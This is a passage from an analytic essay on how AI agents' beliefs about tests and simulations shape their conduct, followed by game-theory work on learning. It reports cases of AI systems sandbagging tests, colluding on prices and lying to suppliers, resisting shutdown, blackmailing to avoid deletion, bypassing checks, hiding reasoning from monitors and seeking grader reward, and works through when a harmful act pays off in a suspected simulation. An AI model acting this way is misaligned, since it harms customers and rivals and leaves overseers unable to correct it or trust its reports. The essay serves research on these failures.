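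This gives the sensible forecast, but the forecast depends on the starting point. If the AI instead thought that the human expects it to show low capabilities every time, it would believe that she learns nothing from the display. It would then expect her to always release the AI, because release would be worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 to her on average, and it would have no reason to hide anything.

The existence proof also does not extend to the copies in Kovařík and colleagues' game, which cannot remember whether they have already taken the test. Ideally, a theory of testing would cover both problems, since an AI may be unsure whether it is in a test and also wrong about what the examiner wants.

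Kovařík and colleagues reproduce reasoning by Claude 3.7 that shows such a change. The model had read that a high score in biology would prevent its release, and it planned to give some wrong answers. It then guessed that the real test might be of its ethics or of how well it followed instructions, and submitted correct answers. It suspected a test throughout, but changed its view of what the examiner was testing.

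### The price of being wrong about reality

The AI in these examples worries about what the tester will do. The other effect of evaluation awareness needs no such worry, only the thought that nobody will get hurt. Suppose that a harmful act gains the agent 10 either way and costs 100 only when the situation is real. If the agent gives probability *s* to a simulation and weighs nothing else, the act is worth

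10 − 100(1 − *s*)

to it on average. This is above zero when *s* is above 0.9, so the agent acts once it is more than 90 percent sure of a simulation. At 95 percent, the act seems to be worth 5. If the situation is real, the result is −90. More generally, the threshold is one minus the gain divided by the cost, so a cost of 1,000 would raise it to 99 percent.

Better judgement does not remove the danger. If 19 out of 20 situations of a certain kind are tests, an agent that is 95 percent sure it is being tested has the right level of confidence, yet it commits the harmful act in all 20, including the real one. This may not matter much for ordinary work. The coding assistant has 1,000 tests and 10,000 real tasks, so if it can't tell them apart, it should put the chance of a test at about 9 percent. But an opportunity to steal a company's secrets may come up far more often in tests than in real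 life, because testers worry about it. Each additional test of this kind gives the agent more reason to assume that the next such opportunity is also a test.

The example leaves out the tester's reaction. If the agent expects any tester who sees the harmful act to impose a penalty of more than 10, the act is never worthwhile, however sure the agent is that it is being tested. So the same suspicion can lead one agent to refrain from the act and another to commit it, depending on what each thinks the tester will do. An agent that follows a firm rule against fraud never makes this calculation.

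### Vending machines side by side

Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models behave over long periods without supervision, has records of several agents writing about being in a simulation. Its *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model a simulated vending machine to run for a year and scores it by its final bank balance. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, orders by email and sets its own prices. Some suppliers are adversarial, according to Epoch AI's separate description of the benchmark, also titled *Vending-Bench 2*.

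That game has only one model, but in Vending-Bench Arena several models run machines at the same location and can email one another. In July 2026, the players were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, and each had the mission of making more money than the others. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of these games, describes what the models knew. The simulation told each model that its machine stood next to the others on a busy tourist street in San Francisco. The models all had human names, and they knew that their rivals were AI models but not which model was behind which name. They could also write to "management", which replied to every report that it might or might not act, and never intervened.

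In an earlier set of games, in June, Claude Fable 5 competed against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in five Arena runs, Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, and GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 also lied to a supplier about a lower quote from a competing distributor, and it planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the rival's prices. It still finished behind both other models.

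Five runs are very few. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally inclined to collude, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more occasions to propose a deal. Even after allowing for this, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 wrote emails about coordination at more than twice the rate of Opus 4.8.

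In the July games, the models were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a cartel in which nobody would sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to Reece's (2026) summary of TechCrunch's report. To see why undercutting is tempting, suppose customers buy 300 bottles a day and always choose the cheapest. If all three sellers charge $2.15, each makes $65 a day. If one charges a cent less, it makes $192 and the other two make nothing.

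Opus 5's sales of water did fall to zero overnight. According to Сизов, Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but said it would not report Sol to head office, because Sol's conduct was competitive and not fraudulent. When Opus 5 then matched the price of $2.14, Sol complained to management and demanded that Opus 5 be fined or disqualified.

Opus 5 itself broke 11 truces in the July tests. A broken truce is a broken promise to a rival, but if the truce was about prices, it usually also means cheaper drinks for customers. The cartels are therefore the clearer sign of harmful conduct, and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) states that Opus 5 proposed or joined one in all six of its Arena games. (The balance of $11,182 that TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) presents as a result of competition is Opus 5's average from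 running a machine alone.)

Opus 5's successor, Claude Opus 5.5, behaved differently in September, when it played four Arena games against GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7. By Andon Labs' count, it considered colluding about thirty times and decided against it each time. But it continued to lie to suppliers. In a solo run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose, so this was not a memory error. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers.

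### How much the simulation explains

One explanation for the cartels is that the models knew no real customers existed. Andon Labs thinks this awareness often helped Fable 5 excuse its own behaviour. At one point the model reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Claude World reports that Andon Labs was not particularly concerned when Opus 4.6 formed cartels in an earlier version of the test in February, because the model had recognised the simulation. Forming a cartel in a known simulation does not show that a model would form one when real customers could be harmed.

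The comparison with games may not hold for language models. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports an objection from Andon Labs' co-founder that people playing a video game know it is a game, but it is less clear that models reliably distinguish a simulation from reality in a way that limits what they do. If they don't, a model that excuses its conduct in a simulation because nothing there is real may excuse the same conduct in a real shop.

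It is also doubtful that the excuse caused the conduct. In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered proposing a price-fixing agreement to a rival and reasoned that this could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". By its own account, the simulation did not excuse price-fixing, and the plan went ahead under a different excuse. A person who reasoned this way would seem to know that price-fixing was wrong and to be looking for a way around that. A model's written reasoning may not accurately reflect what drives its choices, but this applies equally to the remark about simulated customers.

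Fable 5 also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Fraud against an imaginary insurer harms nobody either. If Fable 5 had been confident enough that it was in a simulation to ignore all harm, it should have taken any profitable opportunity, as the agent with the 90 percent threshold would. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids what a tester would easily detect, and quiet price collusion is harder to spot than outright fraud. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes a further case, in which Fable 5 refused in writing to join a cartel while privately planning to match its rivals' higher prices. This fits the explanation, although businesses often match each other's prices without any agreement, which is usually legal. Alternatively, training may have given the model a stronger aversion to fraud than to price-fixing,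 without the model considering testers at all.

GPT-5.5 worked in the same simulated market and never agreed to collude, so the simulation alone does not make every model collude. But its refusals count against the simulation as an explanation for Fable 5's behaviour only if GPT-5.5 also recognised that the market was simulated. A model that believed the market was real and was unwilling to break the law would also have refused.

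The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is more informative. Between July and September, collusion fell from every game to none, although the vending machine simulation had not become more realistic and the lies to suppliers continued. The rivals had also changed, and there were only four games, but Opus 5.5 had chances to collude and rejected them about thirty times. The most likely reason is that Anthropic trained the two models differently. That training may also have changed what the model believes about simulations, but it would be odd if such a belief stopped it from joining cartels and not from inventing price lists.

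The instructions may also matter. The models had to make more money than their rivals over a long period, with a management that never stepped in. Misconduct was more pronounced in the Arena than in the solo benchmark, although both are simulations, which suggests that competition and the chance to talk to rivals also had an effect. A simulation may be one of several conditions that make misconduct more likely. To measure its effect, researchers would have to change only what a model believes about its situation.

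### An agent that remembers the exam paper

Models can now recognise particular tests as well as tests in general. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon Labs' findings from November 2026, says that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the benchmark while running its vending machine. It remembered the paper about the benchmark, including that every product has a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It suspected a set-up when a supplier went out of business, took a customer's complaint for a test question, and doubted that its trading partners were real.

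These suspicions were largely correct, since the benchmark's description mentions suppliers that cheat or fail and customers who ask for refunds at any time. But they did not help Fable 5.2 earn money. It came 12th, having haggled weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. The suspicion may have made it timid, but earlier Fable models that were less preoccupied with being tested also did badly. Fable 5 made less than Opus 4.7 at every level of reasoning effort, and Fable 5.1 finished with $5,422, about half of Opus 5's balance.

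Kovařík and colleagues had foreseen that models might remember tests from their training data. Developers train models on a large part of the internet, and people write more about useful benchmarks, so a model is more likely to know about them. A company can keep a new test secret, but then other researchers cannot check the results or build on them.

Fable 5.2's habits would be a problem in a real shop. Real suppliers go bankrupt and real customers complain, and an agent that has learned to see these events as parts of a test has no obvious way to notice when they are not. Its response then depends on what it thinks the test rewards. It may give a customer her refund at once if it thinks good service is rewarded, or keep her money if it thinks that she does not exist and only the bank balance counts.

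More than one company's models have this problem. In its November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This makes the first finding harder to interpret, because a model's written reasoning is one of the main places testers look for such signs. Kovařík and colleagues describe how OpenAI penalised an earlier model, o3, for reasoning about deception, and o3 eventually learned to hide the reasoning while the bad behaviour continued. If a future model mentions tests less often, it may suspect fewer of them, or it may have stopped writing its suspicions down.

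## Telling mistaken beliefs from bad aims

An agent that withholds a customer's refund may believe she exists only in a simulation, or it may know she is real and not care. She loses the same amount either way. Proof that she exists would probably get her the refund, but only if the agent was mistaken.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate such cases, calls a harmful act a mistake if the system did not realise it was doing harm, and misalignment if the system knew the user would object and went ahead anyway. The essay gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model thought the code was only slowing the system down, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should prevent a repeat. If the model meant to escape oversight, it will look for a way round the filter, and the company needs stronger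 and more expensive protection.

### One act, two causes

Suppose the laptop's seller asks for the buyer's home address. The principal would mind if her agent gave it out, but she never reads its messages. The table shows what four agents do.

| | Wants what the principal wants | Wants only to close the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Right beliefs | Keeps the address private | Gives it out, knowing that she would mind |
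| Wrong beliefs | Thinks that she would not mind, and gives it out | Thinks that she reads every message and would cancel the sale, so keeps it private |

The two agents that give out the address send the seller the same message, so they are hard to tell apart. The two that keep it private are just as hard to tell apart, although one of them would give it out if it learned that nobody reads its messages. A false belief can therefore be mistaken for a bad aim, and it can also keep a bad aim from showing in what an agent does.

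An agent can also have both a false belief and a disregard for limits. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found both in OpenAI's test agents, which broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents were wrong about how they would be scored, but they knew their conduct was out of bounds. Correcting such a belief may remove the reason for the act, but it leaves the agent as willing to break rules as before.

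A test can separate the two causes if it changes one belief and nothing else. Suppose that one agent in ten cares only about closing the sale, and that such agents give out addresses exactly as often as well-meaning agents that have misjudged the principal. A leak then tells her nothing about her agent's aims, and the probability of a bad aim stays at 10 percent. Now she convinces the agent that she minds. If a well-meaning agent leaks the address again 5 percent of the time, through carelessness, and an agent with the bad aim does so 80 percent of the time, a second leak raises the probability of a bad aim to

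0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 64 percent.

For an agent that has never leaked anything, the useful test is to convince it that nobody reads its messages.

A false statement is not necessarily a lie. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in research on misalignment, prompts a model to be sarcastic or to speak as a medieval farmer. The answers are false, but the model is not trying to deceive anyone.

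*If we had a misalignment warning shot* reviews ten alarming cases for which researchers found harmless explanations. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results after testers planted fake defamatory claims about Anthropic in the real results. It mistakenly believed an attacker had planted the claims as a prompt injection, and it had been trained to ignore prompt injections. In another case, DeepSeek R1 did badly on a mathematics test because it read a warning about the consequences of a high score as an instruction to score low.

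Not all ten cases are clearly mistakes. Claude Mythos Preview completed tasks by methods its users would not have endorsed, because its drive to finish outweighed the risks. If it knew they would object, this counts as misalignment by the essay's definition, even if the drive was meant to be helpful.

### What the grader wants and what the developers want

During much of a model's training, an automated grader scores its outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to get high scores behaves just like one that tries to do what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, told the two apart by changing what models believed about the grader.

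They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of one training run, which built up the model's abilities and included no safety training. For the main experiment on honesty, they trained one copy of o3 on AI-written documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about a world in which OpenAI's grader rewards completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. They trained a second copy on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants tasks completed. They then gave both copies the same tests.

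Stating the grader's wishes in the prompt would have been easier, but a model may disbelieve such a statement or recognise it as a test. The documents describe only what the grader and the leadership want, never how AI models respond, so the model has no behaviour to copy. The leadership has to want the opposite of what the grader wants because a model that learns only about the grader may infer that everyone else agrees with the grader, as Højmark and colleagues saw in their early experiments.

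In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then cannot complete its coding task without it. The table shows how often the earliest and latest versions broke the promise.

| | Taught that the grader rewards completion | Taught that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

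The late version mostly did what the documents said the grader rewarded, although they also said that the leadership wanted the opposite. Before it read any documents, its rate of broken promises was already close to 87 percent, so reading that the grader rewards completion changed little. It may have been acting on that assumption all along. In a second test, the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator. The difference was again small for the early version and large for the late version.

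Højmark and colleagues also used documents to teach the models about harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. These documents set the grader against users, the leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training. Training therefore seems to have made the models give more weight to the grader in particular, rather than to authority in general. The trend was clear on short programming problems and on the task with the promise, but mixed on two other sets of tasks.

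Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose aims they knew. They had trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party: the user, the grader or the leadership. The method usually identified the right one, but on three of four sets of tasks the version trained to please users still sided slightly with the grader. They think its training had not worked well enough. They also tested two models that the safety organisation Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until the models learned to cheat. On one choice of style, the average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 15 and 2 points.

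If a model knows what its developers want but follows the grader instead, the problem is its aims, and a clearer statement of the developers' wishes would probably not solve it. Retraining may not solve it either. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that training against bad behaviour may only correct the model's beliefs about what earns a reward, so that it behaves well but still does so for the reward.

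### Are planted beliefs real beliefs?

A model may not hold a belief planted by researchers the same way it holds one from ordinary training. Earlier work cited by Højmark and colleagues gives some reassurance, because planted facts influenced related tasks, survived hostile questioning and had internal representations close to those of true facts. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method many times to get reliable results. If the method finds nothing in a new model, the model may be indifferent to its grader, or the planting may have failed.

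A model that remembers only one party's wishes is not knowingly defying the other. In one example, the late version of o3 recalled that the grader liked single quotation marks but did not recall that the leadership wanted double ones. If coding tasks remind a model of graders more than of company leaders, some of its measured preference for the grader may come from failing to recall what the leaders want.

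This could inflate the result for any one version of o3, but it would explain the rise over training only if the imbalance had grown too. Højmark and colleagues examined several explanations of this kind, such as later versions absorbing the documents better, and found none that adequately accounts for the rise. The evidence is fairly good for this training run, but it covers only one run and comes mostly from short programming tasks. A more capable model might also notice that someone had altered its beliefs and hide how it would otherwise have behaved.

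### Shutdown and unclear instructions

In 2025 the AI safety company Palisade Research reported that some models resisted shutdown orders before they had finished their tasks. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* lists Gemini 2.5, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 among them. Commentators wondered whether the models were developing a drive to survive. A model could resist without such a drive if it was sure its task was worth finishing, because it would then see little to gain from being interrupted, as in the off-switch game.

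Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that the models had conflicting instructions and that it was unclear which took priority. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of mathematics problems and told it partway through that the next step would shut it down. They varied the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times. They counted a run as a failure unless the model went straight on to the shutdown, even if it only looked around briefly first.

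| What the instructions said about shutdown | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Allow it if a notice arrives | 84% |
| Allowing it takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |

With the clearest instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in more than 500 runs. When the order to shut down came only after the problems were finished, all three models obeyed it every time, even without the clearer wording. After a thousand runs without a failure, the true failure rate is unlikely to be above about 0.3 percent, at least for that exact wording. The researchers did not claim that the wording would work elsewhere, and they did not rule out that the models have a mild preference for survival.

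According to Live Science, Palisade responded by instructing models more clearly to allow a shutdown even with the task unfinished, and to put this above "literally any other instruction". Resistance fell in most models, but o3 still resisted at times and Grok 4's rate rose from 93 to 97 percent. Palisade concluded that neither unclear instructions nor a wish to survive could fully explain the resistance. It thinks the most likely cause is that some models learned in training to put finishing tasks ahead of following instructions carefully.

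The two groups' results conflict less than their conclusions do. The Google DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's wording in their set-up and found it worked less well than their own, so two instructions that seem equally clear to a person can affect a model differently. They did not test Grok 4, which is the hardest case for their explanation because it almost always resisted an order that overrides every other instruction and so leaves little to misunderstand.

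Clearer wording is also an imperfect test of belief. Saying that shutdown takes priority removes doubt about what the user wants, but it also makes the order stronger. A model that already understood the user and slightly preferred to finish the task might obey the stronger order too. The rise from 84 to 100 percent therefore fits either a corrected misunderstanding or a response to a stronger order. A better test would keep the instructions unchanged and ask the model, in a separate conversation, which order the user cares about more. If models that answered correctly still resisted shutdown, misunderstanding would be a poor explanation.

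### Reading the model's reasoning

The Google DeepMind researchers also read what Gemini wrote before it acted. In 89 percent of the runs where Gemini had advance instructions to allow the shutdown but did not comply at once, it wrote that the notice might be part of the puzzle. Gemini may have understood the words but been mistaken about which game it was playing.

In a later study, Google DeepMind researchers found a similar pattern in tests that tempted Gemini to falsify data, cheat at a guessing game or blackmail someone. Gemini behaved unethically less often than usual when its reasoning described the scene as a trap or a safety test, and more often when it described the scene as a puzzle or a simulation. Gemini thought the scene was artificial in all these cases, so its behaviour varied with what it thought the scene was for.

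The researchers sorted the runs by the belief Gemini expressed and did not manipulate that belief, so they do not claim that it caused the behaviour. The belief could be an excuse, as it may have been for Fable 5, which planned price-fixing after calling it unethical even in a simulation. The researchers doubt this because such tests usually judge a model's actions, so an excuse in its private reasoning would not help it pass. This is a good argument against an excuse meant for the examiner, but a weaker one against an excuse that only helps the model get around its own rules.

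A model may not always have a settled belief. In one run, Gemini recognised a "classic AI ethics test", manipulated the data anyway and admired the puzzle's cleverness. OpenAI has observed that models may waver between stated beliefs about whether they are in training or in a test. An experimenter who corrects one of these beliefs may find the model acting on another a few lines later.

Written reasoning can also leave out what matters. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity. In about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, it detected signs that the model was taking a grader into account, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Conversely, reasoning can include statements that barely affect behavior. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites work on a test in which models can blackmail someone to avoid deletion.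 Sentences about self-preservation had a negligible effect on how often the models did so, but removing a prompt instruction to consider what the situation meant for its goals cut Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate from 86 to 18 percent. Someone who read only the reasoning might have attributed the blackmail to a fear of deletion.

Anthropic applies a similar principle in an automated search for the causes of odd behaviour. It bases its evaluation on the measured effects of editing the prompt and does not treat the written explanations as ground truth. *Model Incrimination* still starts from the model's reasoning, because it suggests many guesses, and then tests them by changing the environment.

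In one such investigation, Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to a program that already contained many errors. The check blocked the model's own work until it fixed the errors. In 13 percent of runs, the model bypassed the check, against its instructions, and its reasoning often mentioned how much work fixing the errors would be. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have said that someone else in its place ought to leave the errors alone, but it never did. It also bypassed the check less often when there were fewer errors to fix. So the model did seem to be avoiding effort.

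It was harder to establish whether Kimi knew that the user would object. The investigators let it choose how closely a reviewer would look at its work. They expected a model that was hiding something to prefer a narrow review. Kimi chose the narrow review no more often after taking a shortcut than after honest work. This is weak evidence that Kimi didn't know, because it may have suspected a test or failed to see that a narrow review would protect it.

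Most investigations of this kind have ended with a harmless explanation. That may be because today's models are mostly harmless, or because it is easier to find a confusion than to prove an intention. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests finding out by testing the methods on pairs of models that do the same thing for different reasons. In its example, a model has to repay a friend. One version has a secret instruction to send the money to an account whose address differs from the friend's by one letter. The other pays honestly, and the researchers then misspell the friend's address throughout its records, so that it seems to have paid the wrong account in good faith. An investigator who sees only the two payments cannot tell them apart, but a reliable method should flag only the version with the secret instruction.

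## Learning which game is being played

An agent that pays the wrong account because its records misspell a friend's address will probably find out when the friend complains, and can then correct the records. Practice can fix larger errors too. In the TradeWar simulation, agents that recorded how their deals turned out scored much higher after 20 games than at the start. But evidence only shifts an agent's belief among possibilities it already has in mind, so learning depends heavily on whether the truth is one of them.

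### A grain of truth

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives the classic optimistic result. Players repeat the same game forever. Each knows its own payoffs, starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule and does what is best given those beliefs. If these beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others really use, the players eventually predict each other accurately and come close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. This holds even if they never learn each other's payoffs.

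A small grain can grow quickly. Suppose the buyer's agent is 99 percent sure that a dealer's agent tosses a coin before each sale to decide whether to cheat, and gives only 1 percent to the dealer's agent always being honest. Ten honest sales in a row are certain if the dealer's agent is always honest, and have a probability of 1 in 1,024 if it tosses a coin. After ten such sales, the probability of an honest dealer is

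0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/1,024) = 91 percent.

If the agent had left the honest dealer out, it would still expect to be cheated half the time after a thousand honest sales.

The condition is hard to meet when the other players are learning too, because what they do then depends on what they believe about the agent. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small case in which it holds. Two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma, and each considers only strategies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defect for good. The best reply to any mixture of these strategies is also of this kind, so each player's beliefs include the strategy the other actually uses. If the players also consider tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move, the best reply may not be among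 the strategies they consider. More generally, a Bayesian learner usually has to be more powerful than whatever it is learning about, which cannot be true of both players when they are learning about each other.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) presents games in which no learning rule works. In one example, two players, A and B, each turn a penny to heads or tails once a day. A wins if the pennies match; otherwise B wins. The prizes are an ice cream cone, a milk shake, a coke and a bag of chips, so neither player knows exactly how much the other cares about each result.

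Suppose B has alternated between heads and tails for ten days and tails is next. A expects tails and plays tails. But if B is good at forecasting, B sees this coming and plays heads, and A's forecast was wrong. The same problem arises whenever both players are sure what to play. Both can forecast well only if at least one of them really chooses at random, and a rational player does that only when heads and tails are worth exactly the same to it. If B thinks A will play heads with probability 0.127, B's values *u* for the four prizes would have to satisfy

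0.127 *u*(buy cone) + 0.873 *u*(eat chips) = 0.127 *u*(drink coke) + 0.873 *u*(buy shake).

If B's tastes were drawn at random from a continuous range, this coincidence has probability zero. So in almost every round, at least one player's forecast is badly wrong. Foster and Young prove that this holds whatever the players believed at the start and however far ahead they plan. Their result doesn't contradict Kalai and Lehrer, because no belief can give positive probability to each of the uncountably many strategies that a continuous range of tastes can produce.

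The result concerns games in which each side gains by being unpredictable. Two agents that both profit from honest trade have no such reason to surprise each other. Even in the penny game, the overall share of heads may approach the equilibrium share, so a market's overall statistics can look stable while its agents keep misjudging one another.

### An oracle for everyone

Leike and colleagues found the first large set of strategies with a grain of truth. To do this, they had to avoid an infinite regress. If the buyer's agent predicts the seller's agent by running a copy of its program, and that program runs a copy of the buyer's, neither ever finishes. They used an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with a probability above *p*?" The programs can also consult the oracle, so it has to answer questions about programs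 that depend on its own answers.

Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be false. But the oracle may answer at random when the true probability exactly equals the threshold in the query, which here is one half. If it returns yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and the answers are consistent.

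With such an oracle, the set of possible strategies includes every strategy that an ordinary computer could follow. It also includes the best plan for an agent that is unsure which strategy in the set it is facing, so a Bayesian learner belongs to the set it is learning about. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) explains why Foster and Young's argument does not apply. The set is countable, which rules out arbitrary small changes to the payoffs, and the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

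Wyeth and colleagues also completed the 2016 paper's unfinished proof that, in a known repeated game, Bayesian players with these beliefs eventually play much as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player could gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy.

If the players do not know the game, a grain of truth is not enough to ensure that they learn their best strategies. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one player of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails and the other always plays heads. The first player wins when the pennies match, so it wins two thirds of the rounds. Either player could win every round by changing its habit, but each is almost certain that any change would reduce its payoff to zero forever. Neither will risk its current winnings, so neither discovers that this belief is false.

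Both papers therefore use Thompson sampling. From time to time, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, with likelier ones picked more often, and acts for a while as if it were true. If all players do this, the probability that each is playing close to its best reply approaches 1. In this version, the players need not know at the start what game they are in or how many opponents they have, if any. In theory, an agent can then learn from experience that it has overlooked a player.

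These results don't provide a design for a working agent. The strategies are only "limit-computable", which means that a program can produce a series of answers that approach the right one, but nobody can tell how close the current answer is. If the program is stopped, its latest answer may be badly wrong. The theorems also don't specify how many rounds the players need. And all the players have to use the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify, except perhaps for partners who share a culture.

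### Discovery through play

The oracle gives an agent a list of every computable possibility. Real agents have much shorter lists, and they can add some possibilities only through experience. Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, calls it discovery when a player adds a possibility it had never conceived of, and distinguishes this from learning, in which the player discards possibilities.

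In Schipper's first example, an employer can do a job herself or give it to a contractor, who has a move she has never thought of. She gives him the job, since that looks better whatever she expects him to do. He uses that move and gets a payoff of 10, and she gets nothing. Both have acted rationally, and the solutions theorists had proposed for such games, including Feinberg's extended Nash equilibrium, all predict this result. Schipper objects that it cannot be an equilibrium in the usual sense of a stable pattern, because it can happen only once. After that, the employer knows about the move and does the job herself.

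Players can also deliberately let others discover more of the game. In another example, a man and a woman want to coordinate on one of two outcomes but disagree about which is better. The man can also opt out for a guaranteed payoff of 2, but the woman does not know this. He opts out in the first of two rounds. She gets nothing in that round, but she learns that he had this option. When he stays in for the second round, she infers that he is aiming for the outcome that gives him more than 2, and she goes along with it.

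Schipper proves that if the players keep playing and updating what they are aware of, they always reach a game in which play reveals nothing new, which he calls a self-confirming game. The process must end because awareness never shrinks and there are only finitely many versions of the game.

AI agents may not meet the conditions for this. One condition is that a player's awareness never shrinks, but the agent Ash recognised an impostor in one Discord channel and had no record of it in the next. Schipper also assumes that players know their own payoff when a game ends, but mentions Röntgen, who discovered X-rays without realising at once that they were harmful. Similarly, an agent that has given a stranger its principal's address knows the price of the laptop at once, but harm from the disclosure may take months to appear.

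### Mistakes that nothing reveals

Players in a self-confirming game can still be seriously mistaken about it. Schipper extends the job example so that the employer also has a move the contractor has never thought of. She can make it only if he first does the job in a particular way, and it would leave both better off. He prefers his own selfish move, so he never sees hers. From then on she does the job herself, knowing what he is missing but having no way within the game to tell him. Similarly, a shopping agent that always asks for delivery may never find out that a dealer adds a free warranty for buyers who collect their purchases.

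False beliefs about cause and effect can last in the same way. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, compare two stories. In colonial India, a governor paid a bounty for dead cobras. People began to breed cobras, some of the snakes escaped, and the governor saw from the growing number of cobras that his idea had been wrong. In the other story, an invented tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day, believing that otherwise the sun would not rise. The sun rises every day, just as they predicted. They could test the belief by skipping the ritual once, but to anyone who holds the belief, the risk would seem far too great.

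In what Halpern and colleagues call a steady state, the agent does what seems best under its current beliefs and the results fit those beliefs, so it has no reason to change its behavior or its beliefs. For example, a buyer's agent that opens every negotiation with a compliment may attribute its discounts to the compliments and never try negotiating without them.

An agent that was certain of its causal model cannot update its beliefs when results contradict that model, because Bayes' rule would require it to divide by zero. Halpern and colleagues therefore give their agent fallback beliefs for every possible surprise. For example, if an agent was certain that a paid order always arrives and its laptop never came, it might assign a 70 percent probability to a careless courier and 30 percent to a dishonest seller. It need not have considered these figures beforehand, since they only describe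 how it would react. Even with such beliefs and infinitely many interactions, the agent may not learn the truth or settle on stable behaviour.

### Making room for a new possibility

An agent that has just discovered theft also needs a probability for it. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, who is also a co-author of the paper on causal models, proposed a rule for the older possibilities called reverse Bayesianism. When a new possibility comes up, the old ones give up probability in proportion, so that the ratio between any two of them stays the same. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) gives the rule as

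*π*₁(*E*)/*π*₁(*F*) = *π*₀(*E*)/*π*₀(*F*),

where *π*₀ and *π*₁ are the probabilities before and after the discovery, and *E* and *F* are any two events the agent already had in mind.

Suppose the buyer's agent thinks the seller is flexible with probability 0.6 and firm with probability 0.4. It then realises that the seller might be a thief, and gives this a probability of 0.2. It divides the remaining 0.8 between flexible and firm in the same proportions as before.

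| Seller | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 |
| Firm | 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 |
| Thief | – | 0.20 |

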